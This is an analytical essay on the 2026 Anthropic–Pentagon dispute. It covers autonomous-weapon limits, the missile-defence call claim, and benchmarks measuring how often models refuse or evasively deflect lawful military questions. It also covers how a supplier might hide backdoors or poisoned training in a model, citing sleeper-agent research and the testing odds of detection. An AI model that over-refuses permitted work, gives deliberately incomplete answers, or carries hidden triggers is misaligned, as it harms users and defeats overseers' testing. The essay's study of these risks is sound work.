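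The question is harder with AI agents. An agent might choose a target, pass it to a separate missile battery and trigger the launch. Each part might look semi-autonomous or not like a weapon at all, but together they would select and attack a target with no person involved. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued that it isn't clear where AI agents fall under the current definitions, which centre on the individual weapon. It would be odd if splitting an autonomous weapon into connected parts took it outside the limit, but a contract that borrowed the directive's wording would leave room to argue that it does.

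Whether the limit covers a drone that loses its radio link depends on who chose the target. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course and strike even after losing contact, according to Just Security. The limit permits this because it is semi-autonomous. A drone that loses contact and then looks for a target nobody has chosen is autonomous, so the limit covers it. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says was in use by February 2025, can reportedly do this.

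Just Security describes a case between these. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of enemy tanks that a patrol aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. May the drones hunt them one at a time? A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. That circle may also contain tanks from other units, and the commander chose only the original formation as a target.

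Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", but a general class such as a model of tank is not, so an order to destroy any tank in the area would make the drones autonomous. The directive has no rule on how far a group can disperse before it stops being the group the operator selected. The Department of Defense had a clearer rule for lost communications in 2012, when a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed not to select and attack new targets by itself if it lost contact. The 2023 text lacks that rule, but it does require a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area to stop or get further input from the operator. A drone with no radio link can't get that input, so it ought to stop. It is unclear whether Anthropic's limit covers the scattered tanks.

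A drone that has lost its link couldn't use Claude anyway, because Claude is a very large model that the military runs on cloud computers. The limit would matter earlier, for example if engineers wanted Claude to write the software that picks the drone's targets. The public policy's ban on designing weapons would clearly forbid that, but the public descriptions of the two remaining limits don't make clear whether they would too. If the limit does cover such work, it would affect a development team with months to find another tool, not troops in combat.

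**Automated cyber defence.** Intruders can do serious damage to a network before anyone reads the first alert, so defenders may want an AI model to block them without waiting for a person. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities altogether, and Anthropic's terms for the military allowed even offensive cyber operations. The weapons limit permits blocking an intruder because doing so is not lethal, although a counter-attack that shut down a power station and killed people would be harder to classify. It is unclear whether the surveillance limit would apply if the defence meant reading large amounts of Americans' traffic.

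The limits plainly cover only one of these uses, a weapon that chooses its own targets outside the defensive cases. In February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorised an offensive autonomous weapon, though it found no official statement ruling this out. If Parnell was right, the limit covered almost none of the urgent operations US forces were then equipped to carry out, and the second factor in the product was close to zero.

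That may change. War on the Rocks argued that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the military is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Pentagon is also reportedly developing armed jet skis that could eventually qualify as fully autonomous. An official signing a contract in 2026 has to consider what soldiers will need for as long as the contract lasts, so Parnell's assurance about the present doesn't fully answer the worry. But his assurance does make it odd to present the weapons limit as an immediate danger to troops.

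### The "grey area" objection

Officials also objected that the limits left a considerable grey area, as one had complained to Axios. Another made the same objection to the news site Semafor, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Tactical operations are the fighting itself, as opposed to planning a war.

Asaro offered Scientific American two explanations for the complaint. The generous one is that surveillance has become impossible to define now that AI can analyse so much data. The pessimistic one is that officials want to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but do not want to say so. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave some support to the generous explanation, saying that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means.

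The scattered tanks suggest that the complaint is partly valid, even if the pessimistic explanation is also true. An officer who isn't sure whether a contract allows something may stop to ask, and in an urgent operation a delay can do as much harm as a refusal. But removing the supplier's limits would not end the uncertainty, because the officer would still have to decide whether the use is lawful. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgment is also vague. Just Security recounts that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation.

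The two approaches differ in who answers the officer's question. Under "all lawful uses", it goes to a military lawyer, who may be in the same room and understands the operation. Under a supplier's terms, the final say on what the terms mean may belong to an executive in San Francisco who knows nothing about the operation. This gives the Pentagon's approach a real advantage, mostly in speed, but a contract could secure much of it by letting the military interpret the terms during an operation and the company object afterwards.

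### The missile question

Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if missiles were headed for the United States and Claude could help stop them. This is the best-known example of the danger, and the two sides disagree completely about the answer.

People familiar with the administration told Semafor that Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic in the middle of the attack (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, 24 February). A defence official later gave the Washington Post a similar account, in which Amodei said, in effect, that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. That is the official's characterisation and shouldn't be treated as Amodei's exact words.

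Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed contract would have let its models support missile defence. Sources familiar with the company's position said it had offered to write an exception for missile defence into the contract. At his meeting with Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

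The reports also differ on the date and the weapon. Albergotti reported that the conversation took place in early December and concerned hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can often manoeuvre. The Post, in an article from late February, reported that it took place "last month", meaning January, and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile, a long-range rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead. The Post treated the two accounts as describing the same meeting. In a sworn statement in March, Michael dated it to 4 December 2025, which is probably right. A source may have confused the two weapons, since the warhead of an intercontinental missile also travels at hypersonic speed.

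Michael's sworn statement is the strongest evidence for the Pentagon's side, but it is narrower than the story in the press. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted him as saying that Anthropic's leadership told officials they would have to "call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. The quoted passage doesn't mention missiles. Michael also used this remark, made in one meeting, to explain why he claimed in his memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". That claim was one of the official reasons for excluding the company.

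Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei may have been describing how Anthropic would deal with emergencies that nobody had foreseen, while Michael was thinking about missiles and took the answer to apply to them. Or Amodei may have given a careless answer in the meeting, and the company may have added missile defence to its drafts during the three months that the two men went on trading them. Anthropic's denial concerns permission to intercept missiles, while Michael's sworn statement concerns exceptions in general. Without a transcript, nobody who wasn't in the meeting can be sure what Amodei said.

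### What a phone call would cost

Michael was right that calling a company during a missile attack would be a terrible procedure, though how terrible depends on the missile. He told DefenseScoop that when a hypersonic missile launches from China, "you have 90 seconds to take it down", but he gave no basis for the figure.

Ninety seconds is a plausible window for defending a ship or base near the launch site, or for a defence that can only fire at one stage of the missile's flight, but it is too short for a missile to cross the Pacific. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 km a second, or roughly 150 km in 90 seconds. It would need more than an hour and a half to travel the roughly 10,000 km from China to the American mainland. An intercontinental ballistic missile is much faster, but still needs about 30 minutes.

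Most of the available time is already spoken for. The defenders have to detect the missile and confirm that it is real, decide to fire, and allow for the interceptor's own flight. What remains is

spare time = total time − detection − decision − interceptor's flight

The table shows this calculation for Michael's 90 seconds and for a 30-minute flight. The three deductions are invented to show the method, and real ones would vary with the weapon and the defence.

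| | Short window | Intercontinental missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total time | 90 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Detection and confirmation | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Decision to fire | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Interceptor's flight | 40 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Spare time | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Left after a 2-minute call | none: 100 seconds too late | 8 minutes |
| Left after a 15-minute call | none | none: 5 minutes too late |

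Two minutes is an optimistic estimate for the call, because someone at the company would have to pick up, be cleared to hear about the attack, understand what the military wanted to do and have the authority to agree. Even a two-minute call is too long for the short window of 90 seconds, and this doesn't depend on the invented numbers.

There would be time for a quick call to the company before an intercontinental missile arrived, but that time would be better spent on a second attempt to intercept it. Suppose the ten minutes are just enough to see whether the first interceptor hit and to send another if it missed. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of success and their failures are independent, two attempts stop the missile 75% of the time. A call that used up the time for the second attempt would raise the chance that the missile gets through from 25% to 50%, even if the company said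 yes.

So any rule that requires a supplier's permission during an attack is unworkable. Anthropic has not disputed this, but it denies ever proposing such a rule for missiles. To show that Anthropic's limits would have caused a delay, the Pentagon would need to point to written terms that required that permission.

There is little evidence of such terms. Judge Lin found nothing in the record, which included the emails between Amodei and Michael, to show that Anthropic had tried to restrict the operational decision chain beyond its usage policies. That finding doesn't quite rule out a calling requirement, since a usage policy could itself include a procedure for granting exceptions. However, the government had every reason to produce any draft containing such a clause, and the support it offered for the "approval role" was Michael's recollection of a meeting.

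Judge Lin also described what Michael had heard as an offer to allow exceptions. If that's right, the phone call would have given the military an extra way to get permission for uses the limits otherwise forbade. Nobody would have needed to call about a use the contract already allowed, such as missile defence under Anthropic's drafts. Even a slow way of getting an exception to a ban is better than none, though a clause agreed beforehand would be better still.

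The Pentagon's own rules already work this way for defensive weapons. Officials decide years in advance which systems may fire by themselves, and the exemption for local defence exists because some attacks leave no time to ask for permission. The exemption may not cover the case Michael chose. A missile aimed at an American city is not obviously an attack on an "installation", and shooting it down in space stretches the meaning of "local". A new system that did this autonomously might therefore need the full senior review, unless officials waived it for urgent military need. Either way, they would have to decide before the missile was launched.

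The example also assumes that Claude would help shoot the missile down. Judging by public evidence, purpose-built software does that work, so a disagreement with Anthropic would not have stopped the interceptors from firing. Claude would matter more in an operation such as searching intelligence reports for mobile launchers before they fired. That example is less dramatic, and Anthropic's terms already allowed such a search as long as people chose the targets.

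## How often models refuse lawful military requests

A model may refuse a task that its contract permits. Anthropic's military terms let an analyst ask Claude where a militia might be hiding its rocket launchers, but Claude could still decline because of its training. The second premise therefore matters less for refusals than for contract terms. A model may refuse a request that resembles something the developer trained it to decline, even if no written limit covers the request. Michael also named refusal as the danger after the Maduro raid.

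### Where refusals come from

After its first training, a language model will continue almost any passage, including instructions for making a bomb. Developers then write sample requests and replies, including some refusals, and train the model to imitate the replies. They also have people or other models compare pairs of replies, and train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. If the preferred reply to a question about poisoning a reservoir is always a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that question and similar ones.

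Lawful military requests can closely resemble dangerous ones. A convoy commander who wants to know how insurgents hide roadside bombs may type the same words as an insurgent who wants to hide one, and the model usually can't check who is asking. A company that serves the public may reasonably refuse both, but refusing the commander is a mistake in a model that only soldiers can use. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argued in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that training models to refuse such requests often works against military users, because military action is violent and soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

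Anthropic trains Claude with both specific bans and general principles, according to Judge Katsas's opinion for the appeals court. The company has disabled certain tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" that sets out how the model should behave. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said its principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

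The specific bans are fairly predictable. Few soldiers need help making nerve gas, although a unit that defends against it might ask similar-sounding questions. It is harder to predict how the general principles will apply. For example, tracing one man's movements through his phone records is routine intelligence work but looks a lot like stalking. Nobody can list in advance every military request that a model might refuse because of privacy or the risk of harm.

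Safeguards can also stop an answer by blocking the request before it reaches the model or by withholding the reply, and the user may see only a blank. This shouldn't happen with Claude Gov, because its monitor can't block anything. If Claude Gov refuses a request, the likely cause is its training, unless a partner such as Palantir has added its own filter.

### Flat refusals and evasive answers

FitzGerald and colleagues sorted unhelpful replies into four kinds. A refusal gives safety or policy as the reason for not answering. A deflection gives only a generic answer or changes the subject, without openly refusing. In the third kind, the model declines because it lacks the information, which has nothing to do with a supplier's limits. The fourth is a blank reply, which the researchers attributed to safeguards and counted separately because safeguards are much easier to remove than trained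 behaviour.

In an urgent operation, a deflection can do more damage than a refusal. A crew whose request is refused knows immediately that it needs to reword the request, try another model or call an analyst. If the crew asks for the weak points of an air-defence radar and gets two paragraphs on how radars work in general, someone has to read them, notice that they don't answer the question and decide whether to ask again. It is even harder to notice that an answer is incomplete. If the model could list five weak points but gives only the three least sensitive, the crew may assume there are only three.

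### The benchmark written by veterans

FitzGerald and colleagues made what they believe is the first set of tests for military refusals. The most important test has 221 questions, which US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The main author spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans drew on a range of tasks, ranks and levels of experience, and aimed for questions that soldiers would really ask fairly often and that today's models would probably refuse.

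The researchers put the questions to 31 public models. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it found one, a second AI model classified the reply. The researchers had tried using the second model alone, but it marked many complete answers as refusals, apparently because the violent subject matter triggered its own safety training.

The rate of flat refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with a median of about 65%. Only three of the 31 models answered more than half the questions. These are the results for some of the better-known ones:

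| Public model | Answered | Refused flatly | Deflected | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
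| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest rate of flat refusals of the 31 models on this test, while OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused nearly everything. These results suggest that refusals are not a problem peculiar to Anthropic. A supplier can accept an "all lawful uses" clause and still deliver a model that declines most of what these veterans asked, because accepting the clause doesn't change how the model was trained. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

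The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast differ in one setting. The model refused twice as often with reasoning on, which means it wrote out intermediate steps before replying. Reasoning doesn't always lead to a high refusal rate, since DeepSeek R1 also reasons before it answers and refused least.

Most of Sonnet's failures to answer came from the model itself. Blank responses made up 12.8% of its results, and the researchers presumed that safeguards caused them. If so, a military customer could have the safeguards removed. That would raise the share of questions answered from 46.6% to at most 59.4%, and probably less, because the model would refuse some of the questions the safeguards had blocked.

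The researchers also built two larger sets of questions with AI. For the first, an OpenAI model wrote 1,047 questions in 62 categories, such as drone swarm coordination. Many of these questions are unrealistic, and some have no answer. One is about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment but doesn't name a carrier. For the second, three models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the best 1,500. Models that refused more of the veterans' questions also tended to refuse more of the variations, with a correlation above 0.9, but refusal rates were much lower on the variations. Sonnet flatly refused 25.7% of them and Gemini 3 Flash 33.0%, which for Gemini was a drop of more than a third from its rate on the veterans' questions.

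### How much weight the benchmark can bear

The veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse. The results show how models handle those questions, but not how often models refuse military questions in general or how often they would refuse troops in practice.

To get an overall rate, you also need to know what share of real requests resemble the veterans' questions. If that share is s, the model refuses those requests at rate r₁, and it refuses everything else at rate r₂, then

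overall refusal rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

Suppose a model refuses 45% of requests like the veterans' questions, as Opus did, and, as a guess, 0.5% of other requests. If one request in 20 is like the veterans' questions, the model refuses about 2.7% of all requests. A special forces team might ask such questions much more often. If they made up three in ten of its requests, the model would refuse about 14% overall. Nobody has published this share for any unit, but it is probably higher in combat than in an office, since soldiers in combat have more reason to ask about weapons and attacks.

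The scoring also has weaknesses. The judge model was given a reply only if it contained one of the telltale phrases, so an evasion without any of them would have counted as an answer. The true rate of deflection may therefore be higher than the table shows. The categories also don't record whether an answer was correct. Three judge models agreed at least 98.6% of the time, but models trained in similar ways could all make the same mistake. The researchers said they would like to check the judges against human ratings in future work.

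All the listed researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military language models. They conclude that the lasting solution is to build such models from the ground up, which is in effect an argument for their own product. The veterans' questions are private, so outsiders can't easily check whether each one is common or whether a military lawyer would approve of it. The company does offer military staff and civil servants an audit of its data and methods.

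However, the researchers also published a result that reflected badly on their own company, EdgeRunner, which had trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, on military material. The original model flatly refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the military version still refused 96.7%. Teaching a model about military subjects evidently doesn't stop it from refusing to discuss them. When the researchers altered the military version to refuse less, it answered 69.5% of the questions instead of 3% and did about 2% worse on other military tasks. Versions that answered more than 90% of the questions did roughly 12% to 23% worse on those tasks.

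### A benchmark with hardly any refusals

The same kinds of models look almost completely cooperative on a different test. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) from Virginia Tech put 519 multiple-choice questions to 21 models, drawing on the law of war, the US rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question asks what principle limits an attack on a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.

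Refusals were rare on the Virginia Tech test, and most of the well-known commercial models refused almost nothing. Johns and colleagues described DeepSeek R1 as one of the less stable of these models because it refused questions in nine of the 12 categories, yet it had the lowest refusal rate on the veterans' questions. The contrast was sharper for GPT-5 Mini, which flatly refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions but averaged 94.3% accuracy on the Virginia Tech test, so it can't have refused many questions there.

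Differences between the two sets of questions explain most of this. The veterans looked for questions likely to cause refusals, whereas Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to keep out violent content, so that sensitive filters wouldn't react to keywords. It's also much easier to pick the right rule from a list of three than to explain how to carry out an ambush. Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of the few refusals they found may have been formatting errors.

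Models still refused some lawful questions after this screening. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, both small models, refused questions about weapons control status, the orders that tell air-defence crews when they may fire. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger these refusals. A Qwen model refused questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because its training had made it avoid disputes over borders and sovereignty. Johns and colleagues pointed out that refusals were concentrated in high-stakes subjects, such as when a unit may open fire or how it must treat detainees. Even when the average refusal rate is low, the rate can therefore be higher for the requests that matter most in combat.

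Based on the two benchmarks, a public model might refuse almost nothing or almost everything, depending on what soldiers ask, so neither figure could serve as the third factor in the product for an urgent operation.

### Refusals that government users met

The only identifiable case is from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with the commercial version of Claude. The district court's order doesn't specify which prompts the model refused. They may have included questions about dangerous germs, since a public health agency has to ask them and Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological weapons.

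Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix Anthropic and its partners arranged. An email in the record, from the exchange between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began on 4 December 2025, describes the problem as "now almost resolved", so part of the problem lasted at least until then.

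The episode partly supports both sides. The model's built-in limits kept a lawful government user from getting answers, though nobody had intended this. But the supplier fixed the problem when it heard about it, and the agency was using a product meant for the public. That kind of fix would also be too slow in combat. Even if Anthropic and its partners had needed only a day to adjust the model, a crew hunting a mobile launcher would have lost its target long before.

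The appeals court suggested there had been other cases. Katsas wrote in the opening summary of his opinion that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and he gave this as part of the Pentagon's support for excluding the company. He didn't identify the occasions in the summary. Stanciuc (2026) also didn't identify them when repeating the finding in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Bot Mutiny's longer account of the ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), doesn't mention a refused task.

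The CDC episode is very probably one of them, because the government's briefs in the California case repeatedly referred to it. It's unclear what the others were, or whether any was military or urgent. "More than one occasion" could also mean several refusals at the same agency.

Katsas's next sentence does concern a military operation, but it describes a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in it. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned that use. Nobody appears to have alleged that Claude refused anything during the operation. If the Pentagon had known of a refusal in combat, that refusal would have been a much better example than a public health agency's trouble with a commercial product.

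A little evidence also supports Anthropic's side. The company said that, apart from the negotiations over the usage restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and Judge Lin listed this among the undisputed facts. Customers don't report every problem, and an analyst who gets a refusal may reword the question or do the work by hand. But staff could hardly have relied on Claude as heavily as they did during the air campaign in Iran if it had refused a third of their requests.

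### Why the public rates don't apply to Claude Gov

Neither benchmark tested Claude Gov, which has different safeguards from the civilian models and can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to an earlier decision in the California case, *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. A public model might well refuse to analyse such a document, since most people who paste one into a chatbot shouldn't have it. Anthropic evidently changed how Claude Gov responds to at least some requests that are suspicious from the public but normal from an intelligence officer.

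It isn't clear how far those changes went. Judge Lin wrote that some of the commercial model's protections also exist on Claude Gov. EdgeRunner's 96.7% is a reason not to assume that a military version of a model refuses less often than the original. But EdgeRunner was adapting another company's model, whereas Anthropic can change Claude's training at any stage.

Michael gave some evidence that the public refusal rates are a poor guide to military use. He said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. If those versions had refused anything like 95% of ordinary military requests, as GPT 5.2 did with the veterans' questions, users would have hated them, and even an official keen to defend the switch from Claude would have struggled to praise them. So the versions on the classified networks must refuse far less, the work in Maven must seldom resemble those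 questions, or both.

Refusal rates also depend on the software around a model. A benchmark usually presents a question by itself, while Maven may add intelligence reports, a map and standing instructions that identify the user as a military analyst. This context can make a lawful purpose more obvious, but it can also include words that trigger a refusal. The models in both benchmarks date from March 2026 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

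### What a fair test would need

A useful test would run the exact version of the model that soldiers use, connected to the same software and data. The testers would take a random sample of real requests from the system's records, including routine ones, so that sensitive questions appeared as often as they do in practice. They would test urgent tasks separately, because a low refusal rate across a headquarters could hide a high rate among the crews with the least time. Officers who know the work would then judge whether each answer was good enough to act on, because a search for "I can't" would miss evasive answers.

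The test would also need to be timed. Testers should let operators reword a request after a refusal, as they would in real life, and count how many get a usable answer in time. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model refuses 4% of urgent requests, that each rewording gets a usable answer for half of those still refused, and that a rewording takes 45 seconds. A crew with 90 seconds to spare can reword twice, which cuts its failure rate to 1%, while a crew with 30 seconds has no time to reword and stays at 4%. In practice the second rewording would probably help less than the first, because more of the remaining requests would be ones the model refuses however they are worded.

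Testing models with single questions isn't enough if the military wants them to carry out long tasks on their own. An agent might read a hundred reports, search a database and draft a plan, and a refusal at any point could halt it or leave a gap that nobody notices. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of a refusal and the chances are independent, about 40% of such tasks will include at least one refusal. Testers would have to record whether the agent got around the refusal or stopped.

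The Pentagon is in the best position to do all this. Anthropic told the appeals court that the department can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If the military can see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, testers could also use them to find the prompts most likely to have caused trouble. No refusal rate for Claude Gov, or for the models that replaced it, appears to be public.

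The sample would have to be large. If testers found no failures in 221 urgent requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 requests with no failures.

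## Whether a supplier can cut off or alter a model during an operation

Besides refusals, officials feared that someone at Anthropic would deliberately take Claude away or tamper with it because the company disliked how soldiers were using it. The third premise would hold in that case too. Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, change how it behaves during one, or deliver a new version months earlier with a hidden change. For the first two, Anthropic would need access to the computers that run Claude. It wouldn't need that access for the third, because the Pentagon would install the new version itself.

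### How the Pentagon's case changed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March, in which he expected Anthropic to interfere during combat "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that it could contain "backdoors". He raised the possibility that the company would "subtly poison the training data", which means slipping in examples that teach a model to misbehave, perhaps only in certain circumstances. Judge Lin read the memorandum as mainly about interference during operations.

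In a sworn declaration for the California case on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic saw his memorandum for the first time that week. It replied with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who swore that the company had no means of doing either.

In his next declaration, dated 24 March, Michael didn't dispute Ramasamy's account. He no longer claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and discussed only the risk in new versions. At a hearing the same day, a government lawyer admitted he was unaware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could update its products without the department's consent. He said an audit of the question was under way. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time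 access was "not DoW's true concern", and that the threat was poisoning.

Judge Lin saw this change as one sign that officials had found their reasons after making the decision. A more generous explanation is that Michael misunderstood how the military had installed Claude and dropped the claim when Anthropic corrected him. But he ran the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and he had made the most frightening version of the argument under oath only a week earlier.

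The government still pressed the point in the appeals court. Michael submitted a further declaration there listing ways Anthropic could "continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in April. One concern seems to have been that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on the installed model. The company replied that only the Pentagon could give them access, and that they would work under the Pentagon's supervision. An engineer with access could do damage, but so could one from Palantir or Amazon, and the Pentagon can withdraw access from any of them.

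### What Ramasamy's evidence covers

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers used to compute its replies. Answering an analyst doesn't change the weights, so the model learns nothing permanent from the exchange. Ramasamy said that a deployed Claude model is static in this sense and can't degrade by itself. Anthropic can't send it a small patch, as a phone maker would. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

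This answers most of what Michael wrote about drift. A static model can still become less useful as the world changes. If an enemy introduces a new radar after training ends, Claude will have information about it only if someone supplies a report. Every company's models become outdated gradually in this way, and Anthropic can't speed up the process during a battle.

Ramasamy also said that the military runs Claude on isolated cloud systems operated by outside defence contractors. Once Anthropic hands a model over, its staff can't log in to it or shut it off remotely. The company also can't see what soldiers ask. In Michael's scenario, Anthropic's leaders shut Claude off because soldiers have crossed a red line, but they could learn of this only from a contractor, an official or the news.

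Ramasamy works for one of the parties, so his word alone would not be enough. But the Pentagon and its contractors run these computers and were in a good position to find a hidden connection. The government didn't rebut his evidence in the California case, and it relied on his description of the testing to support its own argument. It also didn't claim that its audit had found anything malicious. The chance that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude on the classified networks during an operation therefore looks close to zero.

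Suppliers could also interfere more slowly. Anthropic could tell Palantir that the licence was over, and Palantir's lawyers might advise the company to stop running Claude. The contractors could alter the software around the model, such as its standing instructions or the databases it can search, without changing the weights. But a legal demand would normally take days or longer, and the government could respond with a court order or the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had already threatened to use. A crew hunting a missile launcher would probably not lose its tool because of a legal demand, although a headquarters planning next month's campaign might.

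### What testing can and cannot reveal

The remaining fear is that a supplier could hide something in a new version of its model. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that Anthropic could adopt new policy positions and build them into its next model without telling the Pentagon. He said officials can take a rifle apart to see how it was made, but can't do that with a model this large and opaque. Judge Lin asked whether drones posed a similar problem, since any new shipment might contain software that made them destroy themselves. Harlow answered that AI was different even from ordinary software, because nobody could inspect its inner workings in the same way. Parloff (2026) recorded the exchange in live notes, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

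He was right that engineers can't read a model's weights as they would a program's code, which makes testing more important. According to Ramasamy's evidence, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military may use it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those from other models and from people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

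Tests like these are good at finding changes that affect many requests. If a new version refused more requests involving violence, it would probably refuse some of the sample tasks that the previous version completed. This is also the most likely kind of unexpected problem. A company could retrain its model to be more cautious with the public and unintentionally make the military version somewhat more cautious too. Because nobody would be trying to hide the change, testers would have a fair chance of finding it.

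A saboteur would make the change rare. Suppose that it affects a share p of requests, and that a tester who runs into it notices something wrong with probability d. The chance that n randomly chosen tests reveal it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly this falls:

| Tests that would reveal the change (p × d) | Chance of finding it with 500 tests | Chance with 10,000 tests |
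| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% |

A subtle change lowers d because testers are less likely to notice it. If Claude left one launcher out of a list of 12, a tester might not realize that the list was incomplete. If a change affected one request in 100 and testers noticed it one time in ten, they would catch it in about one request in 1,000, which belongs in the table's middle row.

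Researchers have deliberately built models with such hidden behaviour. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describes models trained to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have missed the flaws. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Further training on examples that made a model misbehave sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect.

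In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in theory how someone could use the mathematics behind digital signatures to add a backdoor to a model that sorts inputs into categories. Only a person with a secret key can construct an input that triggers it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testers who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it behaves differently from the clean version. Passing such tests therefore cannot prove that a supplier has hidden nothing.

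Testers can do better if they can also look at the model's internal activity. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple statistical detector could tell very reliably when these models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that this result might depend on how the behaviour had been put into the models. To use such a detector, the Pentagon would need access to the model's inner workings, which a supplier may not want to give.

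However, a saboteur would also have difficulty choosing a trigger. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have to guess, months in advance, what words they would contain during an operation it disliked. A narrow trigger, such as a particular phrase, would probably never appear, while tests based on the military's own scenarios would often set off a broad one, such as any request to help with an air strike. A secret key wouldn't help much, since somebody would have to type it into a classified system at the right moment.

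The Pentagon can also keep the old version. The government accepted that the Pentagon controls when a new model goes into service, so it can run both versions on the same requests for a few weeks and investigate any differences. If something seems wrong, soldiers go back to the old one. Testing does delay the switch to the new model, which matters because AI improves quickly and Harlow stressed that the department needs the latest models. But a military that tries a new version on routine work first is much less exposed to problems with the update than one that replaces the old model everywhere on the same day.

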